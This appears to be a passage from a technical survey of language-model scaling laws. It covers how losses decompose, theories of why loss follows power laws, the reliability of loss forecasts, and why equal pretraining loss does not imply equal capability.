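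Perplexity on this text rose with model size, including in the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on a different collection. All the models improved on it early in training, but the larger ones then got worse. Models of different sizes with equal loss on ordinary text gave these passages different probabilities, so equal loss means similar predictions for text that people write, but not for all text.

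### Errors that every run shares

An alternative to grouping words is to ask whether models of the same size make the same errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions within groups of models that differ mainly in their random seed, and measured how much the loss fell. To combine the predictions, they averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities for each token and rescaled the resulting probabilities to sum to 1.

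Suppose there are only two possible tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. The combined prediction is 0.75 and 0.25. If the first token comes next, the models' average loss is 0.40 nats and the combined prediction's loss is 0.29, which is 0.11 lower. If the second comes next, both losses are higher but the difference is still 0.11, because it depends only on how much the models disagree.

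Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this saving the spread and use it to divide the reducible loss in two:

average loss of the models − E = spread + (combined loss − E)

The last part is error that the models share, which averaging cannot remove. The spread in the next table includes a small correction to estimate how much the loss would fall if a very large number of models were combined. Delphi is an open family with three runs at each size. All losses are in nats per byte.

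| Models | Average loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 0.915 | 0.047 |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 |

From the smaller to the larger Pythia, the average loss falls by 0.327 and the spread by 0.017. Reduced disagreement accounts for about 5% of the gain, and about 7% for Delphi. The rest comes from reducing errors that all the runs of the smaller size share. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of E, because E cancels out.

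The gain from size therefore comes almost entirely from fixing errors that small models consistently make, and very little comes from larger models being less affected by chance in training. These consistent errors could come from too few parameters or too little training text. Pythia models trained on the same text at every size, so parameters are the obvious explanation for them. The largest Delphi models also trained on far more text than the smallest, so the extra text may explain some of their gain.

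Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that disagreement makes up a growing share of the reducible loss as models get larger, because the spread shrinks more slowly than the shared error. This estimate depends on E, so the next table recalculates the share for several values of E. The last three cover the range the researchers considered plausible.

| Assumed E, nats per byte | Pythia, 14 million | Pythia, 405 million | Delphi, 447 million | Delphi, 9.7 billion |
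|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 7.9% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 8.1% | 11.7% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

An E of zero is unrealistic, but the trend between these two Delphi sizes disappears once E falls to about 0.205. A value that low is possible. In the three cases described earlier, the coupled formula, in which size and data interact, lowered the estimated irreducible loss by 0.4 to 0.6 nats per token. A reduction of that size would lower the middle estimate from 0.317 nats per byte to roughly 0.19 to 0.24.

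Ravanbakhsh and colleagues say the uncertainty in E is their most important limitation. They also ran a check that avoids it, using a larger model's predictions in place of the true probabilities. Disagreement again made up a growing share of the error in all five families they tested, though its size depended on which model served as the reference. The share probably does grow, but this is not established, and it is much less certain than the shrinking of the spread itself.

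They also sorted tokens into six groups by difficulty, measured by how uncertain a separate 7-billion-parameter model was about each one. Because this reference model was fixed, each group contained the same tokens at every model size. Disagreement between Pythia runs shrank faster on easy tokens than on hard ones, so hard tokens made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. The grouping doesn't separate tokens that are hard because the model lacks knowledge from those that are hard because the writer could have chosen several different words.

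### Ranking the right token higher

A model can have a high loss because it ranks the correct token below others, or because it ranks that token correctly but gives it an unsuitable probability. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss along roughly these lines. For each token in the test text, they counted how many other tokens the model had rated above the correct one. They then calculated two things for each rank e:

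- p_e, the share of test tokens whose correct answer had that rank
- Q_e, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to those correct answers

With C as the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e = Q_e/C, the loss is exactly

L = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e/q_e) − ln C

The first term, error-entropy, is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a good model is first. The second term, self-alignment, measures how far the model's probabilities at each rank are from how often the token at that rank is correct. The quantity ln C is called confidence.

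For example, suppose a model ranks the correct token first 70% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.6, and second 30% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.2. Error-entropy is then 0.611 nats, self-alignment is 0.006 and −ln C is 0.223, which add up to the loss of 0.840.

Yan and colleagues measured the three terms in 32 public models of up to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia, web pages and computer code. Error-entropy fell steadily as models grew. Self-alignment tended to rise, and confidence had no consistent trend. They conclude that error-entropy is the only part of the loss that follows a power law, and that it makes the whole loss appear to follow one.

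The evidence for the power law is weaker than this suggests. It comes from 12 comparisons, one for each of three families and one for all the models together on each of three kinds of text. In ten of them, a straight line on logarithmic axes fitted error-entropy better than the whole loss, but in nine of those ten the share of variation explained was less than 0.05 higher. In the other two, Pythia and GPT-2 on web pages, the line fitted the whole loss better. The fits to all the models together also mix different tokenizers and amounts of training text, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size.

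Yan and colleagues also propose an explanation for the bend in the curve of loss against size. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, so the terms that don't follow a power law matter more as models grow. The standard explanation is an irreducible loss, which produces the same bend by itself. None of their fits includes one, so they did not test their explanation against the standard one.

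Error-entropy must level off too. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a perfect predictor would rank "all" first, but another word would still follow 56% of the time. Its error-entropy would be 1.21 nats, which is its entire loss at that position.

Error-entropy is also not strictly a share of the loss, because it can exceed the total loss when the term −ln C is negative. Suppose half of all tokens are certain and the other half are choices between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0.34 nats and an error-entropy of 0.50, because pooling the ranks discards the information about which tokens were certain.

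Independent evidence supports the broader observation that larger models improve mostly by identifying the right token more often. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models using only the probabilities themselves, not the text. If a model were regularly overconfident, for example, such a correction would lower its loss. The best corrections lowered the loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%, even in the smallest models. Small models therefore have little to gain from adjusting their confidence. To match a larger model, they would have to extract more information from the text about which token comes next.

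## Explanations of the smooth curve

Theorists disagree about what a larger model gains that lowers its loss. It may learn more separate skills, learn to use longer contexts, or represent the same words and concepts with less interference between them. Any explanation also has to account for why average loss falls smoothly, roughly following a power law.

### Skills learned in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta. A quantum could be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first.

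Suppose that every token requires exactly one skill, and that a random token requires the k-th most common skill with probability

p_k = c / k^(α+1)

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tokens whose skill the model has learned have an average loss of a, and the others have an average loss of b. After the model has learned n skills, its loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill the model lacks. It is approximately c/(αn^α), so the part of the loss above a shrinks in proportion to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss is a power law in N with exponent α.

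In this invented example, α is 0.35, each skill takes 10,000 parameters, and learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from 6 to 1.8 nats.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 16.5% | 2.49 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 7.4% | 2.11 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 3.3% | 1.94 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1.5% | 1.86 |

Each token improves in a single jump, but the jumps happen at so many different sizes that the average falls smoothly.

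Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 500 artificial problems whose frequencies followed a power law. They also measured the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Loss on a few tokens fell sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in the larger group depend on several skills. That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any gradual curve. The researchers had only one run per size, so they could not rule out noise as the cause of some sharp drops.

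They also tried to measure how often models need each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicts an exponent of α + 1, which is 1.08 with their fitted α of 0.083. But that fit had no floor for the loss, and including one nearly doubles α, which would raise the prediction to about 1.16. Hoffmann's α of about 0.35 would raise it to 1.35. The measurement is a weak test of the theory because it is compatible with all three predictions.

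The effect of data is a stricter test of the theory. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it learns grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is α/(α+1). With the refitted α of 0.348, the predicted data exponent is 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes instead that models learn skills one after another, which would make the exponents for model size and training steps equal.

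The original theory also treats size and data as separate limits. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) revises it so that parameters and distinct text jointly determine how many skills a model learns. The benefit of size then depends on the amount of text, as Videau and colleagues found.

### Whether single tokens improve in steps

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual held-out tokens. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays level, drops and levels off again. They took the midpoint of the drop as the token's learning time.

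The drops in individual tokens' loss had nearly the same average shape for web text, mathematics and code, and differed mainly in when they occurred. Many tokens were learned early, and progressively fewer were learned later, roughly following a power law. Combining this distribution of learning times with one average drop closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. In examples from three runs, the same token's loss dropped at about the same time, so the drops are probably not just noise.

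Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis across model sizes, using 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Again, sigmoids fit the losses of individual tokens well, and the distribution of the sigmoids' midpoints reproduced the overall curve. This supports the idea that learning is stepwise with model size as well as with training time.

The evidence that a token's loss falls in steps as model size increases is less direct, however. A sigmoid has four adjustable constants and can also fit a fairly gradual decline. The largest model used only 12 times as much compute per token as the smallest, whereas Michaud's largest model had more than 300 times as many parameters as the smallest. A token whose loss drops at several sizes over the wider range could show just one step over the narrower one.

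Steps alone don't explain the power law either, because they leave open why learning times follow a power law. An experiment with arithmetic problems suggests that the mix of difficulties matters. When Wang and colleagues made ten levels of difficulty equally common, the average loss fell in roughly a straight line. In ordinary text, the model learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that needed a long context later than those that needed only a few words.

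### Why rare skills may need a larger model

In the quantization model, a small model lacks the capacity to learn rare skills. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by inserting new tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to learn an invented ordering of 100 tokens and compare pairs of them. The rarest version of the task appeared about once in every ten training batches.

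Models learned the tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned rarer tasks. The larger models also did better on pairs they had not seen in training, so they had not just memorised the examples. This is good evidence that size helps with rare material, and it fits the finding that larger models outperform smaller ones most on rare words.

Storage space and the spacing of examples both limited learning. When Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but left longer gaps between them, the models learned the task less well. The researchers think that a small model learns something from each rare example, but updates from common text overwrite it before the next one arrives. They found more of this interference in a 20-million-parameter model than in a billion-parameter model, and they regard interference as one explanation among several.

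Skills may also depend on one another, a possibility the quantization model leaves out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

### A longer usable context

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* instead explains the fall in loss by the length of context that a model has learned to use. The derivation begins with the differential loss, the change in loss when the context grows by one token:

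Δ_n = L_n − L_(n−1)

L_n is the average loss with n tokens of context. The differential loss is negative if the additional token lowers the loss and zero if it has no effect.

The rest of the derivation has four steps:

1. The conditional entropy of text approaches its floor as n^−γ, in line with the weaker version of Hilberg's hypothesis.
2. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β.
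3. In D training tokens, chance produces false correlations of about 1/√D. Real ones stand out only up to a distance n*, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
4. Suppose that a model gains nothing from tokens beyond n* and quickly learns to use everything nearer. Its loss is then close to the conditional entropy at n*, so its reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted data exponent is therefore the exponent for conditional entropy divided by twice the exponent for correlations.

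| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, simple stories written by a language model | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, a tenfold longer usable context would take about 58 times as much text and would cut the reducible loss by about half.

The measured exponents agreed with these predictions within their uncertainty, except when the TinyStories fit included the largest datasets. The theory also predicts how loss at each context length changes with the amount of data. After rescaling with γ and β, these curves fell approximately on a single line, which is a stricter test than matching one slope.

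The agreement covers a limited range, because the usable context was only a few tens of tokens even with the most data. The value of γ comes from the losses of trained models, so it is not a fully independent measurement, although several architectures gave similar values. The predicted exponents are also much lower than the 0.366 in the refitted Hoffmann formula, at about half that value for TinyStories and less than half for WikiText. Liu and Gore (2026) suggest in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the theory describes early training, after which the loss falls with an exponent nearer one third.

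The derivation predicts how loss varies with training data, not with parameter count, and the experiments used models large enough that size did not limit the loss. The loss at each position is evidence against extending the derivation by assuming that larger models use longer contexts. Even in small models, loss falls by about 0.4 nats between tokens 50 and 500, so these models use contexts of that length, and most of the difference in loss between model sizes appears in the first ten tokens.

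### Power laws without power laws in the data

Both the quantization model and the context-length theory attribute the power law in loss to power laws in text. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data are necessary, using sequences without them. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links, and generated each sequence by repeatedly moving from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each point served as a token, so predicting the next token meant learning which points were linked.

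Loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. When two-layer transformers were trained on data without a power law, their loss still fell as a power law towards a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for dataset size. The best exponential curves had about 7 times the squared error for model size and 24 times for dataset size. In the quantization model, if all skills were equally common, loss would fall in a straight line as parameters increased and then stop falling.

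Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer models on increasingly realistic generated language. The simplest generator chose each token using only the one before it, and others were small transformers trained on web text.

| Training sequences | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Language, one previous token | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
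| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Token frequencies should be similar in all four language datasets, because even the simplest generator roughly reproduces them. Yet the size exponent halves across these datasets, so token frequency alone cannot determine it. The quantization model could still explain the change if more realistic text requires a different mix of skills.

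### Overlapping representations

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that loss depends on a model's width, m, which is the number of dimensions in its internal vectors. A model has to represent far more features, such as words and concepts, than its vectors have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Three vectors can be at right angles to one another in three-dimensional space, but a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. Because of this overlap, activating one feature partly activates others, which is called interference.

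When many vectors are spread evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The extra loss is roughly proportional to this average, so doubling the width m should halve that part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested this in small networks that compressed and reconstructed lists of features. When a network represented only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the others occurred, as in the quantization model. When it represented all the features with overlaps, the loss fell as about 1/m for several very different frequency distributions, and only very uneven frequencies changed the exponent.

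In four families of language models, the squared overlaps in the output layer also fell as roughly 1/m. The fitted exponent for loss against width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. To predict the exponent for parameter count, Liu and Gore added the effect of depth, ℓ, the number of layers:

L = E + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3)

The depth term assumes that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The parameter count N is about 12m²ℓ, so if width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³ and both terms shrink as N^(−1/3). The predicted exponents for size and data are both one third, which is close to the refitted 0.348 for size and fairly close to 0.366 for data.

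The match is encouraging but does not establish the mechanism. Liu and Gore estimated the width and depth terms for Pythia from only six models. In the Farseer grid, width and depth rise in exact proportion, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Liu and Gore's formula also adds the effects of size and data, whereas Videau and colleagues found that the two interact across the Farseer grid.

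*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that measurements of the output layer don't show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. Other theories can also fit curves of loss against width. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) limit the width of a simple predictor with fixed random embeddings. The curves they predict closely match results on real text but depend on how uneven word frequencies are.

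Results from Barkeshli's two-layer models are harder to explain by superposition. With conventional training settings, their average size exponent on web text was 0.35. Their widths ran from 64 to 2,048, and most of their parameters were embeddings, so this corresponds to a width exponent of only about 0.4. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold for large, well-trained models, which may explain the difference.

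### Observations that would separate the theories

A useful experiment would be to vary how often skills occur in the training text and measure the size exponent again. The quantization model predicts a different exponent, while Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change. Barkeshli's results favour a changing exponent, but they come from very shallow models and would need to be repeated with deeper ones.

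Varying width and depth independently would test Liu and Gore's formula. They estimate that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64 for Hoffmann's models. Kaplan's group compared models with nearly equal parameter counts and ratios of about 715 and 33. With the coefficients from Hoffmann's models, the formula predicts that the size-related loss would be nearly twice as high in the wider model, a difference of roughly 0.3 nats, but the measured difference was at most 3%, or about 0.07 nats. The formula could still be right if the best ratio for Kaplan's models was closer to 150.

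Another test is to average the predictions of models trained from different seeds. If features overlap at random in each run, averaging should cancel most of the resulting errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that reduced disagreement between runs accounts for only 5% to 7% of the gain from size. Either random interference explains little of that gain, or the overlaps follow a similar pattern in every run, perhaps because related words always overlap. Comparing the overlaps across seeds would show which is true.

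The most direct test of whether models learn separate skills would track the loss on individual tokens across many closely spaced model sizes, with several random seeds at each size. If models learn skills whole, a token's loss should drop sharply at about the same size in every run. If larger models mainly reduce interference, the loss should decline gradually, and averaging over seeds should remove the apparent jumps.

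## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Forecasters can extend the curve of loss against model size without knowing why it has that shape. Their estimates of a larger model's loss from the losses of smaller ones have held up well when developers kept the training recipe fixed. Forecasters also use the estimated loss to infer what the larger model will be able to do, which works under narrower conditions. Parameter counts, whose growth is often treated as a measure of progress, have become a poor guide to it.

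### Where Kaplan's laws had to fail

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own laws contradict each other if extended far enough. Under their rule for using compute efficiently, loss falls with compute C as C^−0.050, while the number of training tokens D grows only as C^0.27. But the amount of text also limits the loss, which can fall no faster than D^−0.095 however large the model is. Since 0.27 × 0.095 is about 0.026, this limit falls only as C^−0.026, so the compute law must eventually predict a loss below it.

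"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its predictions of loss from compute and from dataset size begin to conflict at about a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though the parameter count could be off by a factor of ten either way. The paper expects the laws to fail at or before that point, and speculates that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy per token of text.

Most of the contradiction disappears under Hoffmann's rule. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the data-limited loss falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law requires. This is only a rough check, because Kaplan's group measured the compute law's exponent of 0.050 in runs that did not follow Hoffmann's rule. Still, the predicted breakdown seems to come mostly from the Kaplan group's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, so it is weak evidence of a limit on transformers. Later work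 traced that rule largely to how the group counted parameters and tuned small models. Kaplan's 1.7 is probably close to Hoffmann's published floor of 1.69 only by coincidence, since the two groups used different text and tokenizers.

### The record of loss forecasts

The best-known advance forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's own codebase that was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that researchers made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using its partial results. They fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant for the loss that more compute cannot remove, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close. Conditions were favourable because the small models used the same methods as GPT-4 and the formula included the constant. This is a single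 success that OpenAI published afterwards, so it shows that such a forecast can work but not how often.

More recent tests show that a good fit does not guarantee a good forecast. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) reused Hoffmann's runs, as recovered by Besiroglu and colleagues. Hoffmann's formula matched the runs well when they fitted it to all of them. Its predictions were noticeably worse when they fitted it only to runs with little compute, leaving a fifty-fold gap in compute between those runs and the largest ones they tested it on. Widening the gap made the predictions worse still.

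Their alternative treats the reducible loss as an endless list of errors, in which the n-th error starts at P/n^p. With B as the batch size and K as the number of training steps, the basic version is

L(N, B, K) = E + [sum of P/n^p for n above N] + [sum of (P/n^p) × (1 − γQ/n^q)^(2K) for n up to N] + noise

A model with N parameters can correct only the first N errors, so the rest remain however long it trains. Each training step shrinks the errors the model can correct, but later errors shrink more slowly because Q/n^q decreases as n increases. The constant γ is the learning rate. The noise comes from estimating each step from a limited batch, and larger batches reduce it.

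Size and training interact in this formula. If we ignore the noise, the gap between a model with N₁ parameters and a larger one with N₂ is the part of the errors from N₁ + 1 to N₂ that training has removed so far. The gap therefore widens as training continues, which matches the direction of the interaction Videau and colleagues measured.

Li and Maddison tested the formula on models similar to Pythia, with up to 2 billion parameters. It predicted losses for runs with up to 1,000 times the compute of those used to fit it, and its predictions were better than those of Hoffmann's formula. It has more adjustable constants than Hoffmann's, but extra constants don't automatically improve predictions for runs outside the fit. The largest compute budget was about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so the result does not show how well the formula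 would work for today's largest models.

### How an error in the floor grows

Suppose the true loss has a floor of 1.8 nats and an exponent of 0.35, and a forecaster trains three models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. A curve with a floor of 1.7 nats and an exponent of 0.294 fits the smallest and largest models exactly and misses the middle one by 0.007 nats, a difference that could easily be chance.

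| Parameters | True loss | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.600 | 2.600 | 0 |
| 316 million | 2.335 | 2.342 | 0.007 |
| 1 billion | 2.157 | 2.157 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 1.960 | 1.932 | −0.027 |
| 100 billion | 1.871 | 1.818 | −0.053 |
| 1 trillion | 1.832 | 1.760 | −0.072 |

At a trillion parameters, the forecast is off by 4% of the loss. The true loss there is only 0.032 nats above its floor, so the error is more than twice the improvement that larger models could still bring. Papers usually report forecast errors as a percentage of the whole loss, which makes them look small because most of that loss is the floor.

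The error is worse when the forecast is used to choose a model size. The forecast curve reaches a loss of 1.85 nats at about 44 billion parameters, while the true curve reaches it at about 276 billion. Training models over a wider range of sizes helps more than repeating runs at the same three sizes, because the two curves differ most outside the range those three sizes cover.

### Models with equal loss

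The clearest evidence that loss predicts ability comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer, and tested them on 12 tasks at various points in training. Models with the same loss had about the same accuracy, whatever their size. Xia and colleagues had earlier found that models of different sizes with the same loss also made similar predictions on individual groups of tokens.

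In Du's experiments, accuracy on some harder tasks, such as exam questions and school mathematics, stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. Small models that never reached that loss did not improve on these tasks, so on a plot of accuracy against size, only large models would appear to have the ability. The 2.2 figure applies only to Du's text and tokenizer.

Even within one model family, loss does not determine the score on a test. In a multiple-choice question, the result depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.25 while a wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.30, the loss on the right answer falls by 0.22 nats, but the model switches to the wrong answer. The GPT-4 report includes a successful forecast of the pass rate on some coding problems, and also a task on which accuracy fell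 as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### A small difference on a few tokens

Average loss can also hide a large change in ability. Suppose one token in 500 is a step that a model must get right, such as the operator in a line of code. Suppose also that a larger model raises the probability of the correct token at these steps from 0.50 to 0.95 and is no better elsewhere. Its loss falls by 0.64 nats on those tokens but by only 0.0013 nats on average, which is less than the usual difference between two runs with different seeds.

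If a task requires 20 such steps in a row and the model samples from its probabilities, the smaller model succeeds about once in a million attempts and the larger one 36% of the time. If the same improvement of 0.0013 nats were spread evenly over all tokens, each token's probability would rise by about 0.13%, which is too little to notice. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only the average can't tell them apart.

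A model can also have a high loss and still be very capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

This makes it hard to name in advance the loss at which an ability will appear. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test code, but says he does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky,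 a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at what loss.

### When equal loss does not mean equal ability

Du's result depends on the models being trained on the same text. Suppose two models trained on different text are tested on a set that is half code and half prose. One has losses of 1.0 on the code and 3.0 on the prose, and the other has 1.4 and 2.6. Both average 2.0, but the first is probably better at programming.

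A change of tokenizer can have a similar effect. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them better predictors. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the test code into 2% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.9 nats per token would rise by about 0.018. That is most of a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement.

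In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so training after pretraining matters more than it used to. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

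To see how much the later training adds, one needs a measure of ability that covers many tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C here is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. It also reduces each model to a single number, which hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

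The next table lists these capabilities alongside OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's own capability index, AECI, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post. For o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, Ho's figures use the highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
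| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 0.74 units ahead on Ho's capability scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap is well over a year of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it is less capable than o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

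Loss still ranks GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 correctly. Neither is a reasoning model, so their training after pretraining was probably more alike. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits the view that loss predicts ability when everything after pretraining is the same.

### Progress without much growth in size

The losses of OpenAI's models fell so slowly before 2026 that Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, except in GPT-4.5, which was larger. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which uses Ho's method, rose almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years, with the speedup beginning in April 2024.

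The timing does not identify a single cause because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and explicit reasoning within the same few months. One of its four measures, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

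Pretraining has also changed in ways that parameter counts don't reflect. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for the same compute, has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and he says that public estimates have typically been too high. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year, or to about one thirty-sixth over two years. If developers divided that reduction equally between parameters and training tokens, a model could match a two-year-old one with about a sixth of each.

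Better methods also complicate forecasts from small models, because some help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but improve results as much as quadrupling the compute at 10²⁵. A developer who tested it only on small models could reasonably reject it. A curve fitted to the older design would also overestimate the loss of a large mixture-of-experts model. These models also have two parameter counts, total and active per token, and neither is directly comparable to an ordinary transformer's.

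OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, but this doesn't show that model size is the cause, because successive releases can differ in other ways too. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI used more compute or used it more efficiently. Part of the change in slope may also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out data.

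### Leading models of unpublished size

An outsider cannot work out a leading model's parameter count from its loss, even with a perfect formula. The refitted version of Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of about 2.11 nats for all three of these models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 900 billion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 10 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 20 billion | 160 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |

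Unknown differences in methods would widen the range further. Knowing the compute doesn't determine the model's size either. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as training one with 200 billion parameters on 75 trillion tokens. That amount of compute is within Kaplan's limit.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Each company measures loss on its own code, so according to oaoage, only the slopes are comparable, not the losses. Slopes can mislead too, because shorter tokens also make the loss per token fall more slowly. It is safer to compare a company's recent slope with its own earlier one, as with OpenAI's sevenfold increase, provided the tokenizer and test code stayed the same.

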